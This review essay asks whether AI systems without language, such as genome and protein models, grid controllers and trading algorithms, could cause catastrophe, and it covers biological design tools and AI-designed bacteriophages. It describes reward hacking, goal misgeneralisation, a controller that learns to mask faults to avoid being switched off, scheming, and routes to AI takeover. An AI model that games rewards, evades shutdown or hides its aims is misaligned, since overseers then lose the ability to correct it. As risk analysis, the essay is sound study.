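# Catastrophic risk from AI systems with little or no language ability

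## What counts as an AI system without language, and as a catastrophe

An AI system without language takes in and produces something other than human language, such as DNA or protein sequences, sensor readings, prices or commands to a machine. Such systems predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, trade on stock markets and help run power grids. Most current work on catastrophic risk from AI deals with other systems, chiefly large language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leaves narrow systems such as self-driving cars out of its scope. Whether a system that neither reads nor writes could cause a catastrophe has been studied less. The answer depends partly on which systems count as lacking language, and partly on how large a disaster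 must be to count as a catastrophe.

### Inputs and outputs

The definition depends only on a system's inputs and outputs. A protein model takes a string of letters representing a protein's amino acids and returns the likely position of every atom in the folded molecule. A weather model takes a grid of current temperatures, pressures and winds and predicts those values several hours ahead. Repeatedly feeding its output back in extends the forecast to the next week. A power grid controller takes readings of voltage, power flow and demand and sends commands, such as disconnecting a line or raising a generator's output. A trading algorithm takes prices and waiting orders and issues orders to buy or sell. Users can't ask any of these systems in words why it produced its output.

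An AI system without language can be narrow or general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts, defines narrow AI as a system that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. A grid controller and a trading algorithm fit that description. But the report classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, and Evo 2, a model of DNA, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Safety work limited to general-purpose AI may therefore cover these biological models but miss grid controllers and trading algorithms.

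### "Language models" of proteins and genomes

Biologists call some of their tools protein language models or genome language models, but these names are misleading. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained on more than 128,000 genomes containing over 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs (Consens, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). It learned to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four letters of DNA, just as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Similarly, protein models typically treat each amino acid as a token, the basic unit of input, and the whole protein as a sentence (*PlasRAG*).

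The resemblance often extends to the arithmetic. Most leading general-purpose models use a design called the transformer, and so do many biological ones. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, set out its central operation, called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and from that list computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these for all the tokens. Multiplying each token's query by every token's key gives a score for each pair. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps them in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Each token's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. The calculation is the same whether the tokens stand for English words or nucleotides.

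Even so, genome language models resemble chatbots less than their name suggests. Farooq and colleagues point out that HyenaDNA is a genome language model but not a transformer (the same is true of the Evo family), while Enformer is a transformer but not a genome language model. In genomics, "language model" refers to the training task, which is to fill in or continue a DNA sequence.

The prompt is also DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes giving versions of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, parts of well-known microbial genes to complete. A user gives such a model only a sequence to continue, so there is no request for it to refuse.

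### Border cases

Some models accept a few words as input but have little language ability. *An overview of self-supervised deep learning applications to molecular data* describes DNAGPT, a DNA model that takes instruction tokens such as "Human" or "Bovine" alongside its sequences and marks true and false with the letters A and N. *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era* gives the example of a protein model that produces different sequences depending on a family tag such as "Immunoglobulin". A model like this counts as a system without language if arbitrary numbers could replace the words with no loss. That is true of these tags, so both models count.

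Image generators are harder to classify. They take whole sentences, including ones that nobody has written before, and return a picture. Some robot models similarly turn written instructions into movements. These systems have a little language ability, but only for input. Developers can screen the written requests, which they couldn't do with a stream of voltages, but the output contains no words to check. A scientific language model such as Galactica falls outside the category because it reads and writes English, even though its training text included 0.1 billion nucleotides from human genomes, according to PlasRAG.

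The last border case is a language agent operating a specialised model. A language agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts through software tools. It can use a protein model, for example, much as a scientist would, by writing a plan in English, sending the model a sequence and reading the numbers that come back. The protein model still cannot converse, but people can question the agent and read its working, which matters a great deal for oversight.

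### How these systems learn

Such a system learns from data instead of following rules written by programmers. During training, the model makes a prediction from a recorded example, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the recorded outcome and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error. After enough examples, a weather model has learned regularities in the atmosphere.

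Recorded examples are less useful for training a system to act, since often nobody knows the right action in advance. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The designer writes the formula that assigns a reward to each outcome. A trading algorithm might be rewarded for profit, and a grid controller penalized for every overloaded line. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns the system's observations into actions.

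A reward stands in for what the designer wants, but a system can earn the reward without achieving that goal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, recounts one such case. Designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points, which seemed reasonable. The system learned to steer the boat in circles, where it could collect points indefinitely, and did not win the race.

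Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Examples include a storm stronger than any on record and a power grid after its operator has closed two large plants. The model may still do well, but its past accuracy is no longer good evidence that it will. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to gather apples and avoid monsters in a simple game. It also learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them in places without monsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the system stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal, and like the boat's failure, it did not require language.

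A system that acts can change its own later inputs, unlike one that only forecasts rain. A controller's command changes the voltages that it reads a second later, and a large trading order moves the price. A policy can therefore bring about conditions that its training never covered, even without any outside change.

### Three roles in a disaster

Surveys of AI risk mostly sort dangers by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources: malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. Both lists apply imperfectly to systems without language. Sorting these systems' risks by what happens to the output is more useful, because that largely determines who could still intervene.

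An AI system can be a tool whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. A protein design, for example, remains a computer file until somebody makes the molecule. That person may intend harm, but harm can also be accidental, as when an official trusts a wrong flood forecast and doesn't evacuate a town. A list of malicious uses would omit the second case. In both cases the damage depends on a human decision, so safeguards can target that decision, for instance by setting rules on who may use the tool or getting a second forecast from another source.

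The system can also be a controller, a program that repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and sends it commands, often without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars are a familiar example, and they have killed pedestrians. The harm a faulty controller does depends mostly on what it is connected to and how quickly people notice the fault, so even a sophisticated controller poses little threat if it only runs a thermostat.

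In the remaining role, the system is one of many interacting participants, and there may be no fault in any single program. Suppose a thousand trading algorithms each sell when prices fall. Each sale lowers the price a little further and triggers the next, so the market drops even though every program did what its owner wanted. Testing the algorithms one at a time would not reveal the problem. The race comes closest among the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but it involves companies and states hurrying to deploy AI rather than programs reacting to each other within seconds.

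A model's role depends on how it is used, so the same model can change roles without being retrained. A model that forecasts electricity demand is a tool when an engineer reads its forecasts. If the operator connects it directly to the system that starts and stops power plants, it becomes part of a controller, and the system will act on errors that the engineer might have caught.

### Two scales of catastrophe

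People use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models enacted on 29 September 2025, sets a comparatively low bar. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. The act also limits which models and kinds of conduct count, so it does not automatically cover every disaster of that size. As a measure of size, the threshold is clear and easy to apply, but it is also partly a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

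Philosophers who write about global catastrophe mean something far larger. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term loosely for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An event that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss would qualify, while one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not. They set no exact cut-off between the two. Existential risks are a more severe subset, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bales and colleagues use a similarly high bar, and say that the deaths from self-driving cars, though tragic, fall short of it.

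| | Legal scale (SB 53) | Global scale (Bostrom and Cirkovic) |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 10 million dead clearly counts; 10,000 does not |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $10 trillion in economic loss clearly counts; $10 billion does not |
| Extent | A single incident | Serious damage worldwide, even if some region escapes |

The global threshold of ten million deaths is 200,000 times the legal threshold of fifty, so an accident could kill 9,000 people and far exceed the legal threshold without being a global catastrophe. The money thresholds differ by a smaller factor, 10,000. Counting money also makes the legal scale easier for some systems to reach than for others. A failure in a large financial market could plausibly cost a billion dollars in a few hours without hurting anyone, whereas a missed flood warning might kill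 hundreds in a poor district where the buildings were worth very little.

People arguing about catastrophic risk can easily move from evidence for a deadly accident to a conclusion about civilisation. Each later section therefore states which of these two scales its evidence supports, if either. Arguments that connect the two usually rely on knock-on damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that, for many types of destructive event, much of the harm comes from second-order effects on social order. A long blackout, for example, could disrupt water supplies, hospitals and food distribution. Estimates of harm should therefore include more than the first day's deaths, but we cannot assume that every large failure would spread so far. A claim that one would needs evidence about the surrounding society as well as the machine.

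## The case that danger depends on language, and the case against

Researchers have better reasons than fashion for concentrating on language models. Someone who thinks an AI system needs language to be dangerous on that scale could defend the view with four claims:

- Language gives a system breadth of ability, because people write about almost everything they do.
- It gives access to people, whom a system can persuade, and to software, which it can operate by writing commands.
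- It gives a system knowledge of its own situation, such as the fact that its developers can switch it off.
- It lets unskilled people use dangerous knowledge, since they can ask for it in plain words.

All four contain some truth, but they leave out some routes to catastrophe. The older arguments about AI risk did not rely on most of the four.

### Older arguments did not need language

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a machine that learns to win war games. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his warning that if the rules for victory don't match what a country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country's survival to get it. Such a machine needs only a choice of moves and a score. AI researchers call it an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some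 measure.

Later writers added that an optimiser might seek power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to stay on, because it can't play chess if it is turned off. Similarly, an article in Scientific American argues that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch. Philosophers call the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. Bales and colleagues point out that the resulting argument for catastrophic risk assumes only that a system is very good at tasks that help it gain power, not that it has a single, unified general intelligence.

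In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Krakovna listed several reasons to worry about general AI, none of which involved conversation. One was that an optimiser tends to push any variable missing from its goal to an extreme value. A self-driving car whose only goal was to reach the airport quickly would ignore speed limits and pedestrians. Krakovna expected such mistakes to be far worse in general systems than in narrow ones.

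These arguments are better at explaining why a system without language might seek power than how it would gain it. For example, Bales and colleagues imagine a theorem-proving system that uses money to hire research assistants, which would be hard to do without language.

Earlier work on AI takeover dealt with hypothetical machines. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, suggests that large language models were arguably the first real AI systems to make people worry about a takeover. The focus on language came after ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers real systems to study, which happened to be language models.

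### Breadth of ability

A grid controller has learned nothing about banks, and a protein model has learned nothing about banks or power grids. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo, an AI researcher, explains why this might matter. A system can succeed in a narrow domain by memorising many rules of thumb, but that won't work if it has to act coherently for months, cope with many different environments or learn a task from a few examples.

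Ngo's account gives a reason to doubt that narrow systems could take control of society by pursuing simple targets. Suppose a company trains a system to maximise profit, and extortion would be profitable. To learn extortion by trial and error, the system would need feedback about which schemes lead to arrests. But arrests come months later and depend on what victims, witnesses and police decide. Outwitting all these people would take reasoning about as broad as theirs, and a system capable of that would no longer be narrow. Someone who accepts this argument will expect the dangers of narrow AI to come mainly from how people use it. For instance, a small elite might use it to hold on to power, or states might use it to develop weapons that make war more likely.

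One reply is that skills learned over short periods may carry over to long ones. Developers could train a system on tasks lasting three seconds, then thirty seconds, then five minutes. Training would gradually eliminate ways of reasoning that failed on longer tasks, and those that remained might work over months. It is unclear how far skills would carry over in a system without language.

Another reply is that people have often overestimated how much breadth a hard task requires. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* observes that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected. If some dangerous task is like chess in this respect, a system's ignorance of everything else offers little protection.

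### Access to people and software

AI Impacts, a research group, reports the suggestion that humans dominate other species more because they can communicate and store information in their culture than because of their individual intelligence. If so, a system that can't communicate lacks much of what made humans powerful.

A system doesn't need language to use access that its operators have already given it. A grid controller can open a circuit breaker because engineers connected it to one. Similarly, Bales and colleagues suggest that militaries might hand control of drones to AI because it does the job well. Language matters more for gaining access that nobody has granted, for instance by deceiving an employee or writing code that exploits a security flaw.

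Ordinary regulation might be enough for systems with so much direct access, especially since many people distrust AI, but the record in finance is only partly reassuring. US regulators introduced new rules after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, yet in another crash in August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

### Knowledge of its own situation

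The claim about self-knowledge is relevant to Omohundro's chess robot. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the set of moves it searches through, so no amount of computing power would lead it to protect its off switch. I think few people would dispute this for an ordinary chess program.

A chess engine has no way to represent Omohundro's premise that being turned off means playing no chess. A language model can learn this premise from its training text, which contains a great deal about computers, AI companies and off switches.

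The objection goes too far in calling such behaviour impossible by definition. Krakovna recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell with a genetic algorithm, which varies a set of designs and keeps those that score best. They wanted it to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable board. Instead, it produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. The algorithm searched only circuit designs, but those designs had physical effects that the experimenters hadn't considered.

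A controller could likewise learn to avoid being switched off without understanding what it is doing. Suppose engineers take over whenever a certain warning pattern appears in the voltage, and the controller earns no reward while they are in charge. Training will favour actions that prevent the pattern, including any that only mask the underlying fault. The controller wouldn't need to know what an engineer is. This behaviour is much cruder than a plan to escape human control, and whether systems without language can plan or deceive is a separate question.

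### Help for unskilled people

A chatbot can explain a subject to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. A biological design tool works only with sequences, so it is of little use to someone who can't interpret them. Language ability therefore increases the number of people who could misuse dangerous knowledge, although people who already have the necessary skill can do without it.

The opinion piece *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, published in Transformer, argues that a malicious expert would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and that "narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster." But it accepts that losing control of AI depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything humans can.

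The biological example is the only one in the piece that clearly applies to systems without language. Helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb would require explanations, and the harms the piece describes as already happening, such as lost work for translators, come from language models. The piece also gives no measurements of how much a biological model would help an expert. The argument shows that generality isn't logically necessary for a disaster, but estimating the size of the risk requires evidence about particular tools.

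### Tools and agents

An older debate is mainly about whether an AI system acts rather than whether it talks. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives.

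Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no overall goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver. He thought even an AGI could work this way, and should by default, because practically all existing software could run as a tool.

Plenty of software acts without human approval, though. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mix and factory robots move without anyone approving each action. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push more systems in this direction, because human approval takes time. If approval takes up a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can therefore at most double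 its speed by speeding up everything else, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival without a supervisor.

Human involvement may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but from around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

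Branwen also expects agents to learn better than tools, since a system that can choose which data to collect can learn more from less data. A short proof supports the weaker conclusion that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act, and can do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn which situation it is in. It concerns only performance and does not show that agents are safe.

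Even a pure tool can have large effects if enough people follow its advice. Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts when it sends thousands of drivers down the same route, and critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused such apps of making congestion worse. Each driver could ignore the directions, but drivers have little reason to ask for directions they won't follow.

Systems with language can be tools or agents, and so can systems without it. A chatbot that answers questions is a tool, as is Google Maps, while language agents and autopilots both act. If acting without approval makes AI dangerous, a system's lack of language is no reason to rule it out as a danger. Branwen's argument about speed is strongest for controllers and trading algorithms, which often have to respond faster than any person could.

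### The argument that language makes agents safer

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, contrary to the usual assumption, language agents are less likely than other agents of similar ability to cause a "misalignment catastrophe", in which humans lose control of an AGI and this leads to an existential catastrophe. They attribute the lower risk to the fact that language agents' goals and plans are in words.

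Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory and keeps a record of its observations in English. A language model reads the important parts, draws general conclusions and writes a plan for the next day. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day seeking votes. Anyone could find out what Sam was doing by reading his record.

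Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three problems:

- **Badly specified rewards.** Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent could simply receive the instruction to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and would understand that flipping it doesn't count.
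- **Goal misgeneralisation.** A system that learned to open chests in a world with few keys went on collecting keys in a world with far more keys than chests. A language agent could work out that spare keys are useless.
- **Decisions that nobody can interpret.** Gato, a single network trained on text, images and games, gives no reasons for its actions. A language agent writes its reasons down.

To estimate the effect, they start from Joe Carlsmith's probabilities for four steps from AGI to catastrophe. Each probability assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. They then work through one example with large reductions in these probabilities and one with modest reductions.

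| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs similarly | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

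Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should lower the estimated risk about tenfold. That figure is a judgement that falls between the results of their two examples, in which large reductions cut the risk about 200-fold and modest ones about fivefold. They say that precise probabilities are hard to assign.

The argument has three premises that need testing. One is that stating a goal in words avoids the problem of specifying a reward. Stating the goal in words makes the user's request clearer, but developers still use rewards to train the language model that interprets it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that models trained on human approval tend to flatter their users. They also describe a model, InstructGPT, that explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful whether or not the answer was harmful.

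The argument also assumes that the agent acts on the plan it writes down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it usually will, partly because nobody tells the language model that its outputs are driving an agent. That reason is out of date, since developers now train models specifically to work as agents. Turpin and colleagues had already found some contrary evidence in 2023, when two models sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the hint that had biased them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, but a failed attempt with one model is weak evidence about its successors. Oversight methods that rely on words depend heavily on how far people can trust a model's written reasoning.

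Finally, language agents can reduce the risk only if people use them instead of more dangerous systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected people to choose them because they are capable and easy to use, which was a good prediction for office work and programming. But they concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. Balancing a power grid from second to second is plausibly one of these. They suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for such tasks. The agent would then state its overall plan in words, but the module would not explain its individual actions.

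The estimate is conditional on AGI and excludes deliberate misuse, so it doesn't apply to today's grid controllers or to an expert with a biological design tool. The more modest point still applies to them. People can check a stated goal before a system acts on it, and most systems without language don't state one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a future in which advanced descendants of Gato handled physical objects without stating their plans would be much less safe.

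### What a takeover would require

Baum approaches the question from the other end, by asking what an AI system would have to be able to do to take over the world. Drawing on earlier theory, Baum lists six capabilities: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and being economically productive. A seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. Baum combines them in a simple model:

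R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

Here R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results, which depends on its goals. If either probability is close to zero, so is the risk. Baum doesn't estimate these values, and cautions that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

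Of these capabilities, language gives a clear advantage only in manipulating people, and some methods of manipulation, such as distraction, need no words. Systems without language have shown limited versions of some of the other capabilities. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, a narrow form of self-improvement, and a trading algorithm can earn money.

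Strategizing is the greater obstacle. Baum defines it as planning for distant goals in a complex environment with intelligent opponents, while being aware of what those opponents can do. He finds it difficult to imagine a takeover without it. AlphaZero plans against an opponent, but on a board where the rules never change and nothing is hidden, which is very different from planning against governments. In 2024 Baum thought language models also fell well short, mainly because they planned badly, but they have improved a great deal since.

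A system without language could still contribute to a takeover as part of a larger system. Baum mentions a program that played the strategy game Diplomacy using a language model to negotiate with other players and separate algorithms to plan. A more dangerous system might likewise use a language model to deal with people and other kinds of AI to plan strategy.

Baum also describes a gradual takeover, in which people entrust more and more of the economy to interconnected AI systems until people can no longer manage without them. The systems that ran the factories and power stations would not have to persuade anyone, because people would have handed over control for the benefits. Language might still matter at the start, because in Andrew Critch's version, which Baum cites, people use systems with advanced planning and language abilities to develop the other systems.

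### Which threats need language

A takeover would be a global catastrophe, but the argument that one could happen remains largely theoretical. Other threats require much less of the AI. The table breaks the main threats into steps and marks the steps that involve language. "Scheming" means that a system hides its real aims until it can pursue them without being stopped.

| Threat | Main steps | Steps that need language |
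|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A system produces or selects messages, and these change what many people believe or do | Producing the messages; a system that only selects posts can use other people's words |
| Help for novices | An unskilled person asks for dangerous knowledge, understands the answer and acts on it | Asking and explaining |
| Scheming | A system learns about its situation, forms a plan and hides it | Learning about its situation is much easier from text; the other steps may not need it |
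| Expert design of a hazard | An expert obtains a design from a specialised model, evaluates it and makes it | None by the model, since the expert supplies the missing knowledge |
| Control failure | A controller meets unfamiliar conditions and sends harmful commands, and nobody stops it in time | None |
| Market collapse | Trading algorithms react to one another's orders and drive prices down | None |
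| False alarm | A warning model misreads harmless signals, and officials act on the error | None by the model, though officials use language to respond |

Persuasion doesn't always require language ability. A recommendation algorithm can learn from millions of quick reactions which posts keep people angry or attentive. Such a system could influence public opinion while remaining very narrow, although people or other systems would still have to write the posts.

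The threats that need no language from the AI could also differ greatly in size. A control failure or market collapse could cross the legal threshold for a catastrophe within hours, but it would reach the global scale only if the knock-on damage spread across many countries. An expert's design could reach that scale if the result spread from person to person, and a false alarm could if it started a nuclear war.

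## Biological design tools and the risk they add

An expert using AI to design a biological hazard is one of the few routes to catastrophe that need no language from the AI and could do damage worldwide. The expert would use a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes sequences, structures or properties. Scientists build these tools to develop medicines and study living things, and there is good evidence that some of them work. The evidence on how much they would help someone cause harm is much weaker, partly because nobody can safely test this directly.

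### What the tools do

Some tools make predictions about existing molecules. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein structures by training on about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US expert committee's assessment.

Other tools propose molecules that don't exist yet. A researcher specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a particular target in the body, and the tool suggests structures or sequences that might do it. This is useful in medicine because many drugs work by attaching to a target. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several results. AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind tool, produced proteins that held their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier design methods.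 The model ProGen designed enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones, even though some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural enzymes.

Success rates for AI-generated designs vary widely. The EDEN family of models proposed antimicrobial peptides, short molecules that kill microbes, and 97% showed activity in experiments. But AI-generated designs often fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so researchers have to make and test a batch of candidates. This is still usually faster than designing each candidate by hand.

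Biologists describe such work as a cycle of designing a molecule, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The National Academies committee found that AI helps most with generating ideas and designing, and can also help researchers learn from their data. Building and testing still take place in a laboratory.

Biological design tools already have substantial medical benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised computational protein design and structure prediction. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that researchers have used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as well as therapeutic antibodies do. The latest version, RFdiffusion3, is about ten times faster than the previous one, and the University of Washington released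 it as open-source software in December 2025. Any rule that restricted such tools would also slow this research.

### The skill floor and the harm ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes language models from biological design tools by how they add to the risk of biological harm. Language models lower the least skill someone needs to cause harm (the skill floor), so more people could cause it, while design tools raise the worst harm that the most capable group could cause (the harm ceiling).

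Sandbrink illustrates the idea with a sketch that ranks everyone in the world by how much biological harm they could cause. At present, only a few could cause harm on a large scale. In the sketch, language models increase the harm that people across the whole range could cause but barely raise the maximum, while design tools raise the maximum. With both, many more people can reach that higher maximum. The sketch is not based on measurements.

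Biological design tools mainly increase the harm that skilled people could do, rather than the number of people who could do it, because the tools are hard to use. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical outputs. Someone who can do all this and then make the molecule already has most of the skills whose absence stops other people. But even an expert needs a design tool to search through the enormous number of possible sequences.

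Chan and colleagues expect AI to add proportionally less to the abilities of state programmes than to those of less skilled groups. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms if the state programme also had specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

Many specialists distinguish AI that helps more people cause biological harm from AI that increases the worst harm that experts could cause, but nobody has measured the size of the second effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts. Some participants emphasised that chatbots widen access, and others that design tools could extend what sophisticated actors can do. Others cautioned that the constraints of laboratory work made confident claims about either effect difficult. RAND's *Biosecurity governance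 across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which reports on a separate 2025 workshop, says that scientists and policymakers lack a comprehensive understanding of the harm that frontier AI might enable in biology. Researchers can study how much AI helps beginners by giving them harmless laboratory tasks, with and without AI, but directly testing how much it increases the worst possible harm would require experts to try to make something worse than anything known.

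Sandbrink's distinction also becomes less clear when a language agent operates the design tool. The agent can prepare the inputs and explain the results in plain words, so the design tool starts to reduce the skill a user needs as well. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, and lists open-source biological tools alongside language models as a cause.

Chemical design models can also be misused, but Sandbrink expects them to raise the maximum possible harm less than biological design tools would, because chemicals do not spread from person to person.

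### The first AI-designed viruses

In March 2025 the National Academies committee concluded that existing tools could design simple biomolecules, including toxins, but that the threat from these would probably remain local. It judged the tools to be of limited use for altering existing pathogens, because the available data were insufficient and the biology was too complex to model well. The committee found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and knew of no dataset that could train one.

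A local disaster could still meet the legal threshold for a catastrophe. The committee's judgements about pathogens and viruses matter more for a global catastrophe, because these agents can spread.

The judgement about viruses was partly out of date within six months. In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a small natural phage, and laboratory tests yielded 16 viable phages whose sequences differed substantially from known ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this was the first time generative AI had designed a whole genome.

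An AI tool can therefore design a working virus, and suitable training data existed, at least for bacteriophages. Whether these viruses were designed "from scratch" is debatable. Fuller's news release for the National Academies, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025), refers to "a completely new virus", whereas the phages had a natural template. Chan and colleagues also cite work by Black and colleagues in which Evo 2's viable phage genomes stayed within a narrow evolutionary range of known ones. This limits how new the designs were, but the safety concern remains because a close relative of a dangerous organism can be dangerous too.

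The phages infect bacteria, whereas the committee was worried about epidemics in people. According to Chan and colleagues, as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. The committee's assessment still holds on that point, and the published results do not show that these tools could cause a global catastrophe.

The committee expected its findings to become outdated and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which particular advances would prompt a new assessment of the risk. One such advance was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. The phage result comes close to meeting this condition, though one successful project doesn't establish that the models can do it predictably.

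The Evo 2 paper appeared in *Nature* on 4 March 2026. The model can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate DNA sequences around a million letters long. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution. The generated sequences are not necessarily working genomes. Chan and colleagues report that they do not adequately reproduce the large-scale organisation of real genomes, their repeated stretches or the arrangement of the elements that control genes. A benchmarking study from November 2025, which Teran describes, also found that general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity, although further training might close the gap.

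Chan and colleagues warn against treating all such advances as equally alarming. Designing a protein, generating a genome, making a viable organism and making a hazardous one are separate achievements, and an unfamiliar sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

### Obstacles outside the computer

Sceptics have long complained that predictions of AI-enabled biological disaster go beyond the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on both language models and biological tools and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The review predates the phage result, but much of its criticism still applies to claims about human disease.

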